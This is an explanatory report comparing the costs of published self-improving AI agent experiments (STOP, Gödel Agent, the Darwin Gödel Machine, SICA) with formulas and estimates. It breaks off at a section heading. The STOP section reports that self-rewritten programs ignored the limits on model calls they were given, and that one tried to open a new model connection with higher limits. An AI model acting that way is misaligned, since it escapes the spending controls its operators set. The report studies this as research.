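# What published self-improving AI experiments cost, and how that compares with frontier training

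## What a self-improvement run is and how its cost is counted

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself or its successor, tests them and keeps some. As early as 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that would follow once machines could design better machines, and in 1987 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed algorithms in which a system generates and tests modified versions of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and argues that large language models removed an obstacle that earlier systems faced, which was having to search through low-level code or raw network weights. A language model can instead read a program, suggest an edit in plain words and write the code.

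Researchers now often publish such experiments, and some report the cost of a run, which is one execution of a loop from start to finish. The reported costs vary widely. In *SelfSearch* (2026), two search methods that each made ten revisions to a coding agent cost between $7.53 and $12.35. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts one run of its self-rewriting coding agent at about $22,000. A gap that wide reflects a real difference in the amount of work, but smaller gaps often arise because researchers count different expenses.

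### Tokens, GPU-hours and FLOP

The base model is the trained language model that a loop calls. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training, which most published loops don't change. By itself, a base model only continues a text. To fix a bug, it needs a scaffold (many papers say "harness"), an ordinary program around the model made of prompts, tools and a workflow. The scaffold shows the model the bug report, runs the commands the model writes, returns their output and stops the process when the work is done or time runs out. The model and scaffold together make an agent.

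Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb, which *NatureBench* (2026) uses to fill gaps in the logs, is that one token is about four English characters. Providers sell access to their models through an API, a connection by which one program calls another, and charge per million tokens. Output costs more than input. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Input that the provider has stored from an earlier call (cached input) costs $0.50 per million tokens, though storing it for five minutes costs $6.25 per million.

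Input adds more to the cost than a newcomer would guess, because a base model keeps no memory between calls and the scaffold usually sends the whole conversation again at every step. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a system whose agents search for better programs, this growing input added to the cost throughout the search. A hypothetical agent that works for 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each ends with a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but the scaffold has sent 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million. At the Opus prices above, that input costs $12.75 without caching. With caching it costs $1.85, which is $0.625 to store the new tokens and $1.225 to reread the other 2.45 million. Honest reports of the same run's cost could therefore differ by about seven times, depending on whether they account for caching.

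A token count is also a poor guide to cost unless one knows which model produced it. In *ReproBench* (2026), where agents try to reproduce software vulnerabilities, glm-5.2 used the most tokens, averaging 4.9 million a run, but claude-sonnet-4.6 cost the most, averaging $1.92 a run.

Researchers count work on their own or rented chips in GPU-hours instead. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip. Training a small agent for *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making tasks, took about 4 GPU-hours per task on an Nvidia A100 chip, and about 150 in all. GPU-hours on different chips can't simply be added together, because an hour on the newer H100 gets more done and usually costs more. Runs can also use much less than their GPU-hour budget. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, allowed 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours for each paper. Agents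 running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26% of their total allowance, and those on MiniMax-M2.7 used only 10%.

Researchers compare computations across chips by counting FLOP, individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A hypothetical chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. This total does not change with the chip's rental price, so researchers usually use FLOP to compare the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

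### What a loop changes decides what it pays for

Many loops, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite only the scaffold and leave the base model frozen. Almost all of their cost is API calls. Some calls are used to write each change, and usually far more are used to try the changed agent on test tasks. The researchers need no AI chips of their own, only ordinary computers to run the agent's code. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reported two such runs that each cost about $34 in API calls and took 188 and 224 hours of ordinary processor time.

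Other loops add to a body of research results without changing the model or the scaffold. The agent picks an idea, writes and runs an experiment, and records the outcome, and later ideas build on that record. In AI research, the experiment often trains or tests a small model, so the cost includes small GPU jobs as well as API calls. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test environment for research agents, tracked API cost message by message to stop any run that went over its budget. The agents did not use up their budgets, probably because hours of training runs took up much of the time. An agent waiting for a training job occupies a chip but spends almost nothing on tokens.

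A loop can also change the model's weights, by producing examples or scores that a training procedure uses to make the next version of the model. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes such updates as slower than changes to a scaffold and as needing more computation, and Zhang and colleagues left them for future work partly for that reason. Most of the cost is GPU-hours, but not all of those are spent on training itself. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of claims about self-improvement by training, itemises 48 runs on a hosted training service, and most of the money went on generating answers. Testing four versions of a model on 1,163 problems, with 128 attempts at each, took about 600,000 answers, compared with some 270 training steps. The proportion is probably extreme, because an audit needs more test answers than an ordinary loop. But loops that change weights also generate their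 own practice material on the same chips.

### The accounting formula

Each modified version of the agent, model or research idea that a loop produces and tests is a candidate, and one attempt by a candidate at one test task, scored automatically, is an evaluation. The cost of a run is then

**run cost = candidates × (cost of proposing a change + tasks per candidate × cost per task) + training compute**

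The most expensive part of a run is usually testing the candidates. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) notes that testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N attempts, so trying more candidates or testing each one on more tasks multiplies the cost.

As an invented example, suppose a loop produces 20 candidates, each of which costs $1 to propose and is tested on 50 tasks at $0.20 a task. The run costs 20 × ($1 + 50 × $0.20) = $220, of which $200 is testing. Staged evaluation reduces this by testing every candidate on a few tasks and only the promising ones on more. If all 20 attempt 5 tasks and the best 6 attempt the other 45, testing falls to $20 + $54 = $74, and the run costs $94. If each candidate also needed 5 GPU-hours of training at an invented $2 an hour, training compute would add $200 to either total.

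Fu and colleagues published values for most of these terms. In their system, which improves a coding agent, proposing a change cost $0.12 and testing a candidate on 50 programming tasks cost $6.00, fifty times as much. They therefore added a cheap step in between, in which another model compares a new candidate's code with that of up to ten earlier ones, at $0.044 a comparison. The results help decide which candidates to develop and test next. For a run of 20 candidates, the formula gives an estimate of 20 × ($0.12 + $0.44 + $6.00), or about $131. The reported API cost of such a run was $86.80. The formula should overestimate somewhat, because candidates must first pass a test on four tasks and broken ones never reach the other 50. Even so, the match is loose, and elsewhere the paper gives $150 and 30 candidates alongside what looks like the same result.

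The middle term of the formula can be zero during the search, as it is for Ren, Rong and colleagues. Their system writes several modified versions of an agent, inspects the code and merges the parts that fit together, without running any of the versions on test tasks. The money goes on proposing and merging changes, and testing how good the finished agent is costs extra.

### What a reported figure may leave out

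The formula covers a single run that worked. A published total can leave out:

- pilot runs and failed runs
- repeats of the run with other random seeds
- baselines, the older or simpler methods that serve as a comparison
- GPU time, or the final test of the result
- salaries
- discounts and flat subscriptions, which make the amount paid differ from the list price
- the cost of training the base model

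The cost of pilot runs varies widely. In *Phantom Gains*, the small pilots that exposed four of the study's seven failure modes cost $2 in total. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a study of how to make safety tests of AI models resemble real use, earlier prompt variants and pilot runs that do not appear in the paper cost $32,000.

Cost totals can also omit failed runs because their records are missing. The total of $329.36 in *ReproBench* covers 369 of 450 runs, because the other 81 failed through provider errors and timeouts and left no usable records. At the average cost per run, they would add about $72, though some may have stopped early and cost less. Failed runs can also use more tokens than completed ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect agents to tools, the median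 failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. The paper's main cost figures count only completed runs, and it reports the cost of failures separately. Counting only completed runs is defensible when estimating the price of a finished job, but not when drawing up a budget, which has to cover the failures too.

Repeating a run with different random seeds and running baselines for comparison multiplies the total cost. Repeats matter because language models give different answers to the same question, so a single run may owe its result to luck. Fu and colleagues list resource use for single searches, but they repeated one of the searches three more times. If each repeat cost the reported $86.80, the four together cost an estimated $350. A cost column can also count different things in different rows. "Search cost" in *SelfSearch* includes editing and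 testing for the two older methods but only the self-improvement episodes for the new one. The comparison is fair as a measure of what each search consumed, because the new method does not use test scores to guide its revisions.

Some reported costs omit expenses that could change the total's order of magnitude. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), in which agents build parts of other AI systems, counts only API spending. It excludes GPU costs, although the tasks include training models, and the cost of later evaluating the scaffolds that the agents built.

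Published run costs almost never include salaries. Fu and colleagues acknowledge an undergraduate research grant and an internship at the company Sakana AI, but the $34 cost of a run includes neither. Run costs also exclude training the base model, which cost vastly more than $34, because the developer has already paid for it and API users contribute at most a share through the price per token.

### One run, the whole project and the money spent

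A paper's results seldom come from a single run. Suppose researchers compare a new method with two baselines on two benchmarks, using three seeds for each combination. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 runs. At the invented $220 per run from above, the experiments cost $3,960, not counting pilots. The paper could correctly give its cost as $220 per run or $3,960 for the project.

The ratio of total cost to the cost of a single run can be far larger. *Improving Evaluation Realism* is not about a self-improvement loop, but it itemises its spending unusually well. A single basic audit costs $0.80 to $1.50, while the paper's experiments came to about $200,000, enough for 130,000 to 250,000 such audits. One comparison cost $12,800 even though it only scored existing audits. Machine-learning conferences have begun to ask about total spending. The checklist printed in *Agentick* has authors give the compute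 for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the full project needed more than the reported experiments, including failed ones. Authors may still answer no. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), on building harder tests for agents, does so and explains that the costs of its supplemental experiments are unreported.

The $200,000 is the token counts in the logs multiplied by the providers' list prices, so it isn't necessarily what anyone paid. A university with research credits pays less, a developer that runs its own model pays only for the chips and power, and a researcher on a flat monthly subscription pays the same fee however many tokens the agent uses. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate science, relays the further objection that list prices differ more than tenfold between providers, so they cannot be used as a proxy for the cost of serving one more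 request. Some estimates also deliberately differ from the amount paid. The $19 to $34 that *Improving Evaluation Realism* gives for a more elaborate kind of audit is what the audit should cost without a caching fault in the researchers' own software, rather than what it did cost.

Many papers give no dollar figure, so anyone who wants a price often has to estimate it from the number of model calls, evaluations or GPU-hours. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that none of the eight agent-benchmark papers they examined disclosed the cost of running the models in any form. The sample is small, one person scored it in a single pass, and the papers introduce benchmarks rather than study self-improvement.

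Converting evaluations, GPU-hours or FLOP to dollars gives an estimate, which can depend heavily on the unit price chosen. A thousand evaluations cost $120 at the rate implied by Fu and colleagues' figures, but $890 at the average cost of a run in *ReproBench*, where the tasks are longer and the models different. Converting GPU-hours requires a rental price, which depends on the chip, the provider and the year. Converting FLOP requires all of that, plus an assumption about how much of the chip's speed the program used.

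## The cost of the Self-Taught Optimizer, Gödel Agent and Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), Gödel Agent (2024) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) each use a language model to rewrite the scaffold around it, so nearly all of their cost is API calls. The published estimates are about $15 for Gödel Agent and about $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Self-Taught Optimizer has no published dollar figure, only a rough number of model calls.

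### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, begin with a short program that they call an improver. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions of the code, scores each one and returns the best. An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself, and STOP has it do so for a fixed number of rounds. In round t, the previous improver produces the next one:

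**Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)**

Here L is the language model and û, the "meta-utility", is the scoring function for improvers. A good improver makes other programs better, so û runs the candidate on a set of ordinary programming problems and averages the results. If D is that set, and each problem consists of a scoring function u and a starting solution s, then

**û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))**

where the sum runs over all the problems in D.

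Most of the money goes on calculating û, because the only way to score an improver is to let it work, and its work consists of calling the model. On each problem, an improver may call the model up to budget_L times and the problem's scoring function up to budget_u times. In each round, the current improver may score up to budget_û candidates. Zelikman and colleagues therefore give the order of the cost as

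**(budget_u + budget_L) × budget_û**

The accounting formula for a run multiplies the number of candidates, budget_û, by the work of testing each one, which is the term in brackets. Doubling both therefore makes a round four times as expensive. Only budget_L adds much to the API bill, since a call to u runs a small program for a second or two at most.

The code for one variant of the experiment allows up to 25 scorings, each on 5 problems, with up to 5 model calls per problem and 5 answers per call. That makes at most 625 calls and 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 answers. The only total that Zelikman and colleagues publish is about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round in each run, so by "calls" they probably mean answers.

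Zelikman and colleagues report no token counts, so the dollar cost has to be estimated. Each prompt holds a short program and the code of its scoring function, and each answer holds an idea and a rewritten program, so this estimate assumes 500 to 1,500 input tokens and 300 to 1,000 output tokens per call. At OpenAI's 2023 list price for the standard version of GPT-4, $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, a call costs between 3.3 and 10.5 cents, and a round of 3,000 calls costs about $100 to $315. The lower figure falls to about $60 if five answers shared one prompt and the provider charged for that prompt once. A run of four rounds would then cost somewhere between $250 and $1,260. Zelikman and colleagues did five runs with GPT-4 for their main result, which would cost between $1,300 and $6,300 at four rounds each. The token counts are the weakest part of these estimates.

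The Self-Taught Optimizer experiment used the problem of learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each with a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits adds up to an odd or even number. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the starting improver scored 61%. The average over the five runs rose during the first three rounds, although single runs sometimes got worse between rounds. A simpler method, which used its allowed model calls to keep improving the best solution so far, scored 64.2% without self-improvement, so part of the gain could be had at lower cost.

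Reuse gave a better return. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver produced by four rounds of self-improvement and applied it to five new problems without improving it further. On 3-SAT, a logic problem, the score rose from 21.2% with the starting improver to 75.1%. On parity without noise it rose from 59.3% to 81.7%, but on a version of the quadratic assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. They describe self-improvement as an expensive step done in advance whose benefits many later tasks can share, which would make the cost per task depend on how often the improver is used. They chose one of the better improvers for this test, so its full cost should include the runs they did not select.

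Using a cheaper base model didn't usefully reduce the cost of the loop. With GPT-3.5, only three of 25 runs (12%) gained 3% or more, and the average score fell over successive rounds. At that success rate, a researcher would have to pay for about eight runs to get one modest improvement. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly. It also tended to make changes that did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver. Scores with Mixtral, an open-weight model, fell more slowly, partly because many of its changes were trivial, such as better documentation.

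In the STOP experiments, when Zelikman and colleagues described the limits on model calls but didn't strictly enforce them, most of the early programs kept to them. But programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop selected them. At least one proposed solution tried to create a new connection to the model with higher limits. A loop that rewrites its own scaffold therefore needs a spending cap outside the code it can edit.

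Zelikman and colleagues left established coding benchmarks out of their Self-Taught Optimizer experiments, partly because scoring every candidate improver on a whole benchmark would have cost too much. The Darwin Gödel Machine later came close to scoring its candidates that way, which is the main reason it cost much more.

### Gödel Agent and Meta Agent Search

In STOP, the outer procedure that repeatedly calls the improver stays fixed. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this fixed procedure in *Gödel Agent*. Their agent reads its own code in memory while running and replaces parts of it, including the part that decides what to change next. At each step, a language model chooses one of a few actions, such as reading the code, testing the current version on sample questions, changing the code or starting another step. Since the agent decides when to test, the number of evaluations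 varies from run to run.

In Gödel Agent, GPT-4o makes the changes to the agent, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 answers the test questions. Yin and colleagues used four benchmarks of short questions: DROP for reading comprehension, MGSM for mathematics in several languages, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for graduate-level science. The agent could test itself on 128 validation questions from each benchmark except GPQA, where it had 32 and attempted each five times.

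Yin and colleagues put the cost of a complete process of 30 self-modifications "across" the four benchmarks at about $15. It isn't clear whether that covered one benchmark or all four. They ran the process six times on each benchmark, so the 24 runs would have cost about $90 in total if $15 covered all four, and up to $360 if it covered one. The main expense was the agent's growing memory of what it had already done.

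The Gödel Agent paper compares its $15 cost with $300 for Meta Agent Search, which Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) introduced in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. In that method, a "meta agent" writes a complete new agent in code, reviews the design twice and tests it on validation questions, with up to five attempts to repair errors. It stores the agent and its score in an archive, which it rereads before writing the next one. The meta agent never changes, so it designs other agents rather than modifying itself.

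The $300 figure for Meta Agent Search is correct, but it seems to cover more than Gödel Agent's $15. Hu and colleagues estimate that a run, including search and evaluation, cost about $300 on the question-answering benchmarks and about $500 on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. They searched separately for each benchmark, so $300 covers only one of the four question-answering benchmarks. If Gödel Agent's $15 covered all four, the comparable cost for Meta Agent Search is $1,200, which is 80 times as much rather than 20.

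Yin and colleagues attribute the saving to feedback, which lets their agent change direction and reach a good design sooner. Model prices probably explain little of it. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) reran Meta Agent Search for *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* and report that it also used GPT-4o as the designer and GPT-3.5 to run the agents. Both methods also stopped after at most 30 steps on these benchmarks.

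A more likely cause is the number of evaluations in each total. Testing 30 new agents on 128 validation questions takes 3,840 evaluations, and each may need several model calls, because many of the designs combine several answers or have copies of the model debate each other. Hu and colleagues also ran more tests than the search needed. On ARC, they ran all 25 discovered agents five times on each of 60 held-out puzzles to plot progress, which took 7,500 evaluations, compared with 2,500 on the validation puzzles that guided the search. If they did the same on the question benchmarks, with the 800 test questions that Yin and colleagues used, about 24,000 of some 28,000 evaluations played no part in the search. The $15, by contrast, seems to cover only the self-modification process. No published breakdown shows how much of the gap this explains, but it could be most of it.

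Gödel Agent scored slightly higher than Meta Agent Search on all four benchmarks, but only the gap in mathematics, 64.2% against 53.4%, was larger than the margins of error. A version without restrictions scored far higher, including 90.6% in mathematics, mainly because it began calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. Those calls raise the cost of every later question, and the $15 doesn't include them. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, the agent by contrast failed six times to improve its model-based method, then wrote an ordinary search program that solved every puzzle without model calls. Of 100 trials on mathematics, 14 ended with an agent worse than the original, so a budget should allow for some unsuccessful runs.

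El and colleagues asked whether the money spent on automated design ever pays for itself. Let F be the cost of designing an agent, c what it costs per question and p the share of questions it gets right, and let c₀ and p₀ be the same quantities for the best existing agent. After n questions, each correct answer from the new agent has cost (F + n × c) / (n × p), compared with c₀ / p₀ for the old one. The new agent becomes the cheaper source of correct answers after

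**n = F / (c₀ × p/p₀ − c)**

questions. If its cost per question has risen by a larger factor than its accuracy, the bottom of the fraction is negative and the new agent never catches up, however many questions it answers.

In the experiments by El and colleagues, the new agents broke even on only two benchmarks, DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions each. In mathematics, the best variant of the search raised accuracy from 38.4% to 53.5%, a 39% increase, but never broke even, which implies that its cost per question rose by more than 39%. Each result is an average of only three runs, and GPT-3.5 answered the questions, so 15,000 shouldn't be treated as a general threshold. The formula still applies to any loop that produces a more elaborate agent.

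They also found that rereading the archive was a poor use of money. When the meta agent reread all earlier designs, the agent it finally chose scored 52.2% on average, compared with 55.9% when it worked only from the seven hand-written agents it started with. Rereading also made each new design more expensive than the last, because the prompt kept growing. Showing the meta agent only the seven best designs so far gave an average of 55.2%.

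### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after a theoretical machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test on coding tasks. Because their agent is a coding agent, the test is supposed to measure the skill it needs to rewrite itself.

The loop starts with one simple agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each of the 80 iterations produces one candidate in four steps.

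1. The loop picks a parent from the archive of working agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a bug report.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces the candidate.
4. The loop tests the candidate on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The choice of parent depends on both performance and novelty. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working offspring receives the weight

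**w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)**

and the loop picks parents at random in proportion to their weights. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has four offspring, its weight falls to 0.1, so the weaker one has a fair chance. The authors wanted this because a change that lowers the score may still be needed for a later improvement. In their main run, the ancestors of the best agent included two that scored worse than their own parents.

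Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and the benchmark runs tests to check whether the agent fixed it. Zhang and colleagues evaluated candidates in stages to control the cost. Every candidate first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. Candidates that pass this check attempt 50 more. A candidate that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts another 140, for 200 in all.

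### Taking the bill apart

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions as baselines, at about $10,000 each. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the modifying never improved. The other had no archive and always modified the most recent working agent. The only other prices they give are for testing. Running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in several programming languages, cost about $5 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

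That makes $5.83 per SWE-bench task, so the 10-task screen costs $58 per candidate, the 60-task stage $350 in total and the full 200 tasks about $1,170. If all 80 candidates had attempted 60 tasks, testing alone would have cost $28,000, more than the total reported cost. Many must therefore have stopped at the screen. The paper's finding that only 51.3% of the candidates (41 of 80) kept basic editing ability supports this.

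| Assumption | Evaluations | Estimated testing cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 candidates attempt 60 tasks | 4,800 | $28,000 |
| 41 attempt 60 tasks, 39 stop after 10 | 2,850 | $16,600 |
| 41 attempt 60 tasks, 39 fail at no cost | 2,460 | $14,400 |

The lower estimates leave $5,400 to $7,600 of the $22,000 for everything else, including o1's proposals, the 80 self-modifications and the 140 extra tasks for the strongest candidates. Running those extra tasks cost about $820 each time. If nothing else cost anything, the remaining money would cover six to nine runs, which is a plausible number.

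This is a rough consistency check and can't reconstruct the actual cost. Only 26 of the baselines' 80 candidates (32.5%) could still edit code. At $5.83 per task, testing those on 60 tasks would cost $9,100, and running the other 54 on the 10-task screen would add $3,150. The total of about $12,250 exceeds the reported $10,000, so either broken agents stopped early and used few tokens, or the average task cost less than $5.83. The cost per task also can't have been constant, because Zhang and colleagues say that the better agents cost more to run than the original one.

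Zhang and colleagues don't divide their $22,000 cost estimate between proposing changes and testing them. They give no token counts and don't say whether the estimate accounts for cached input or how many candidates reached the last stage. The whole project cost more than $22,000, since the main run and the two baselines on SWE-bench come to about $42,000. The researchers also tried a version that always modified the best agent so far, did preliminary runs to set the thresholds and tested the finished agents with other models, but they give no price for any of these.

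Zhang and colleagues use Polyglot as evidence that the method can be much cheaper. At $5 for 60 tasks, testing 80 candidates on up to 60 tasks each would cost at most $400, about a seventieth of the corresponding SWE-bench figure. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote all the self-modifications in that experiment. If each one cost as much as a typical SWE-bench task, which could be far too high or too low, the 80 together cost about $470. Proposing changes would then have cost more than testing them, the reverse of the usual pattern. The paper doesn't give a total for the Polyglot run, and the cost of the tests alone is a poor guide to that total.

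### What the $22,000 bought

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original, at a cost of about $730 per percentage point gained. The loop's changes included tools that view and edit selected lines instead of whole files, and a workflow that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best.

| Version | Estimated cost of the run | Final SWE-bench score | Cost per point gained |
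|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | $22,000 | 50.0% | about $730 |
| Original agent makes all changes | $10,000 | 39.0% | about $530 |
| No archive | $10,000 | 23.0% | about $3,300 |

The version without self-improvement cost the least per point gained. The full DGM cost $12,000 more and gained another 11 points, or about $1,090 per extra point. The simpler version isn't necessarily the better buy, because its progress slowed early and another $12,000 might have added little, though no one reports having tried. Removing the archive was clearly a false saving, since it halved the cost but lost nearly all of the gain.

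These figures rest on one SWE-bench run of each version. On 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The final agent is also the best of many, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to favor a lucky one. On Polyglot, for example, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Repeating the Polyglot run three times gave an average of 40.7% on the 50 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the loop itself seems fairly reliable. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on at most 200 tasks. At $5.83 per task, testing on all 500 would have cost about $2,900 per agent.

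The improved scaffold also helps other models, which makes the price look better. The $22,000 run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of the tasks and the improved one 59.5%, a larger gain than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. Anyone who adopts the scaffold gets these gains without paying for the search again, but still pays the higher running costs.

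The Polyglot run transferred much less well. Its best agent gained only about one point when Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, for example from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains this small could easily be noise. The same agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the original. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, up from 14.2%. The more expensive SWE-bench run seems to have produced the more general scaffold, but its higher cost may not be the reason, since each benchmark had only one main run and the tests used different models.

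### The authors' defence, and the flaws in the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues accept that the experiment "require[s] considerable compute". They defend the expense partly by arguing that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. This is reasonable, but 80 iterations can't show that the DGM would have kept improving, and they leave that question open.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also compares the DGM's $22,000 cost with the cost of human labour. Companies with full-time expert engineers built many of the leading agents on the SWE-bench leaderboard, whereas the DGM matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, without a person designing each change. The paper gives no figure for the human labour, and the $22,000 excludes the salaries of the researchers who built the loop, chose its thresholds and checked its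 logs. The DGM also scored below the best closed-source agents, so it hadn't replaced the most expensive engineering labour.

They also argue that many important methods, including the training of language models, were costly at first, and that better models and cheaper computation will bring the price down. Later self-modifying agents, such as the system by Fu and colleagues, did cost far less to run, but part of that saving came from producing fewer candidates and testing them on fewer tasks rather than from cheaper tokens.

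A more serious problem came to light after the experiment. Zhang and colleagues had chosen SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered its tasks, so that the loop wouldn't waste money on ones that no agent could solve. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the whole set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on 3 September.

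The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, have tests that can mark a correct answer as wrong. If the DGM's 200 tasks contained the same proportion, about 33 of them were unreliable. Evaluations on those tasks cost as much as any others, and their results could have led the loop to reject good changes or o1 to look for faults in a correct solution. Faulty tests lower the scores of the original and improved agents alike, so they are unlikely to have created the 30-point gain.

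The possibility that the base model was trained on the benchmark tasks is harder to dismiss. The agents before and after self-improvement used the same base model, so both had access to any solutions it had memorized. But a scaffold that makes several attempts and picks the best might also be better at retrieving those solutions, in which case some of the gain would be recall. Zhang and colleagues suspected that SWE-bench was in most models' training data. They also gave o1 the benchmark's hidden tests when it proposed improvements, although they found no sign of hard-coded answers when they read the logs and code changes.

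The rise from 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot is the most reliable measure of what the $22,000 bought, because the search never used that benchmark and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes it as less likely to be in the training data. The cost works out at about $1,500 per point, twice the figure based on the SWE-bench scores.

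## How later self-modifying agents changed the bill

Testing candidates accounted for most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 cost. Later self-modifying agents changed the total by running fewer tests, allocating them differently or running them on a cheaper model, and some added new work to the loop. Their published totals are mostly lower, but they cover different numbers of candidates, so cost per candidate is often the better comparison.

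### SICA puts the price into the objective

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a loop from about the same time as the DGM. Its agent, SICA, starts with more components than the DGM's first agent, including helper agents and an "overseer" model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck. Each iteration tests the newest version on every benchmark problem. The best version so far then reads the archive of earlier versions and results, chooses an improvement and writes it into its own code.

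The DGM sometimes modifies a weaker agent. SICA always modifies the best one, and price and speed help decide which is best. For each problem, the utility is

**U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))**

where the score runs from 0 to 1 and the cost is what the agent spent on that problem. The loop stops any attempt after 300 seconds and halves its utility. Saving $1 per problem adds 0.025 to U, exactly as much as 5 extra percentage points of score or 30 seconds saved. A new version that solves 4 points more but costs $1 more per problem therefore ranks below the old one. Above $10 a problem, further spending makes no difference to U. The formula decides which version makes the next change, but it puts no limit on what the whole run may cost.

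Robeyns and colleagues spent about $7,000 on API calls for a run of 15 iterations. Their agent mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini as a reasoning helper. The average cost per problem for each of the 16 versions, including the original, ranged from $1.58 to $2.70. They tested the agent on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, 50 programming-contest questions from LiveCodeBench, and two benchmarks of their own on editing files and finding definitions in code. If their own benchmarks also had 50 problems each, testing all 16 versions would have cost about $6,500, leaving some $500 for the self-modifications, or about $35 each.

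SICA cost less than a third as much as the DGM in total, but it produced 15 new candidates rather than 80. Each candidate cost about $470, compared with $275 for the DGM. This is probably because SICA has no staged evaluation, so even broken versions go through the full set of tests.

The score on the SWE-bench problems rose from 17% to 53% at iteration 14 and ended at 51%. With only 50 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the results varied accordingly, with scores of 44%, 27% and 53% at iterations 12, 13 and 14. The average cost per problem across all four benchmarks fell slightly, from $1.91 to $1.70, whereas the DGM's better agents cost more to run than its original agent. The cost term in the formula may explain the difference, but confirming that would require a comparison run that ignores cost.

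In a second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, SICA hardly improved. The o3-mini model alone already scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks, while the starting agent built around it averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning aids in a scaffold interrupt a model that has already learned to reason. A loop that edits only the scaffold can add little in such a domain, whatever it costs to run.

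### The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates making candidates from testing them

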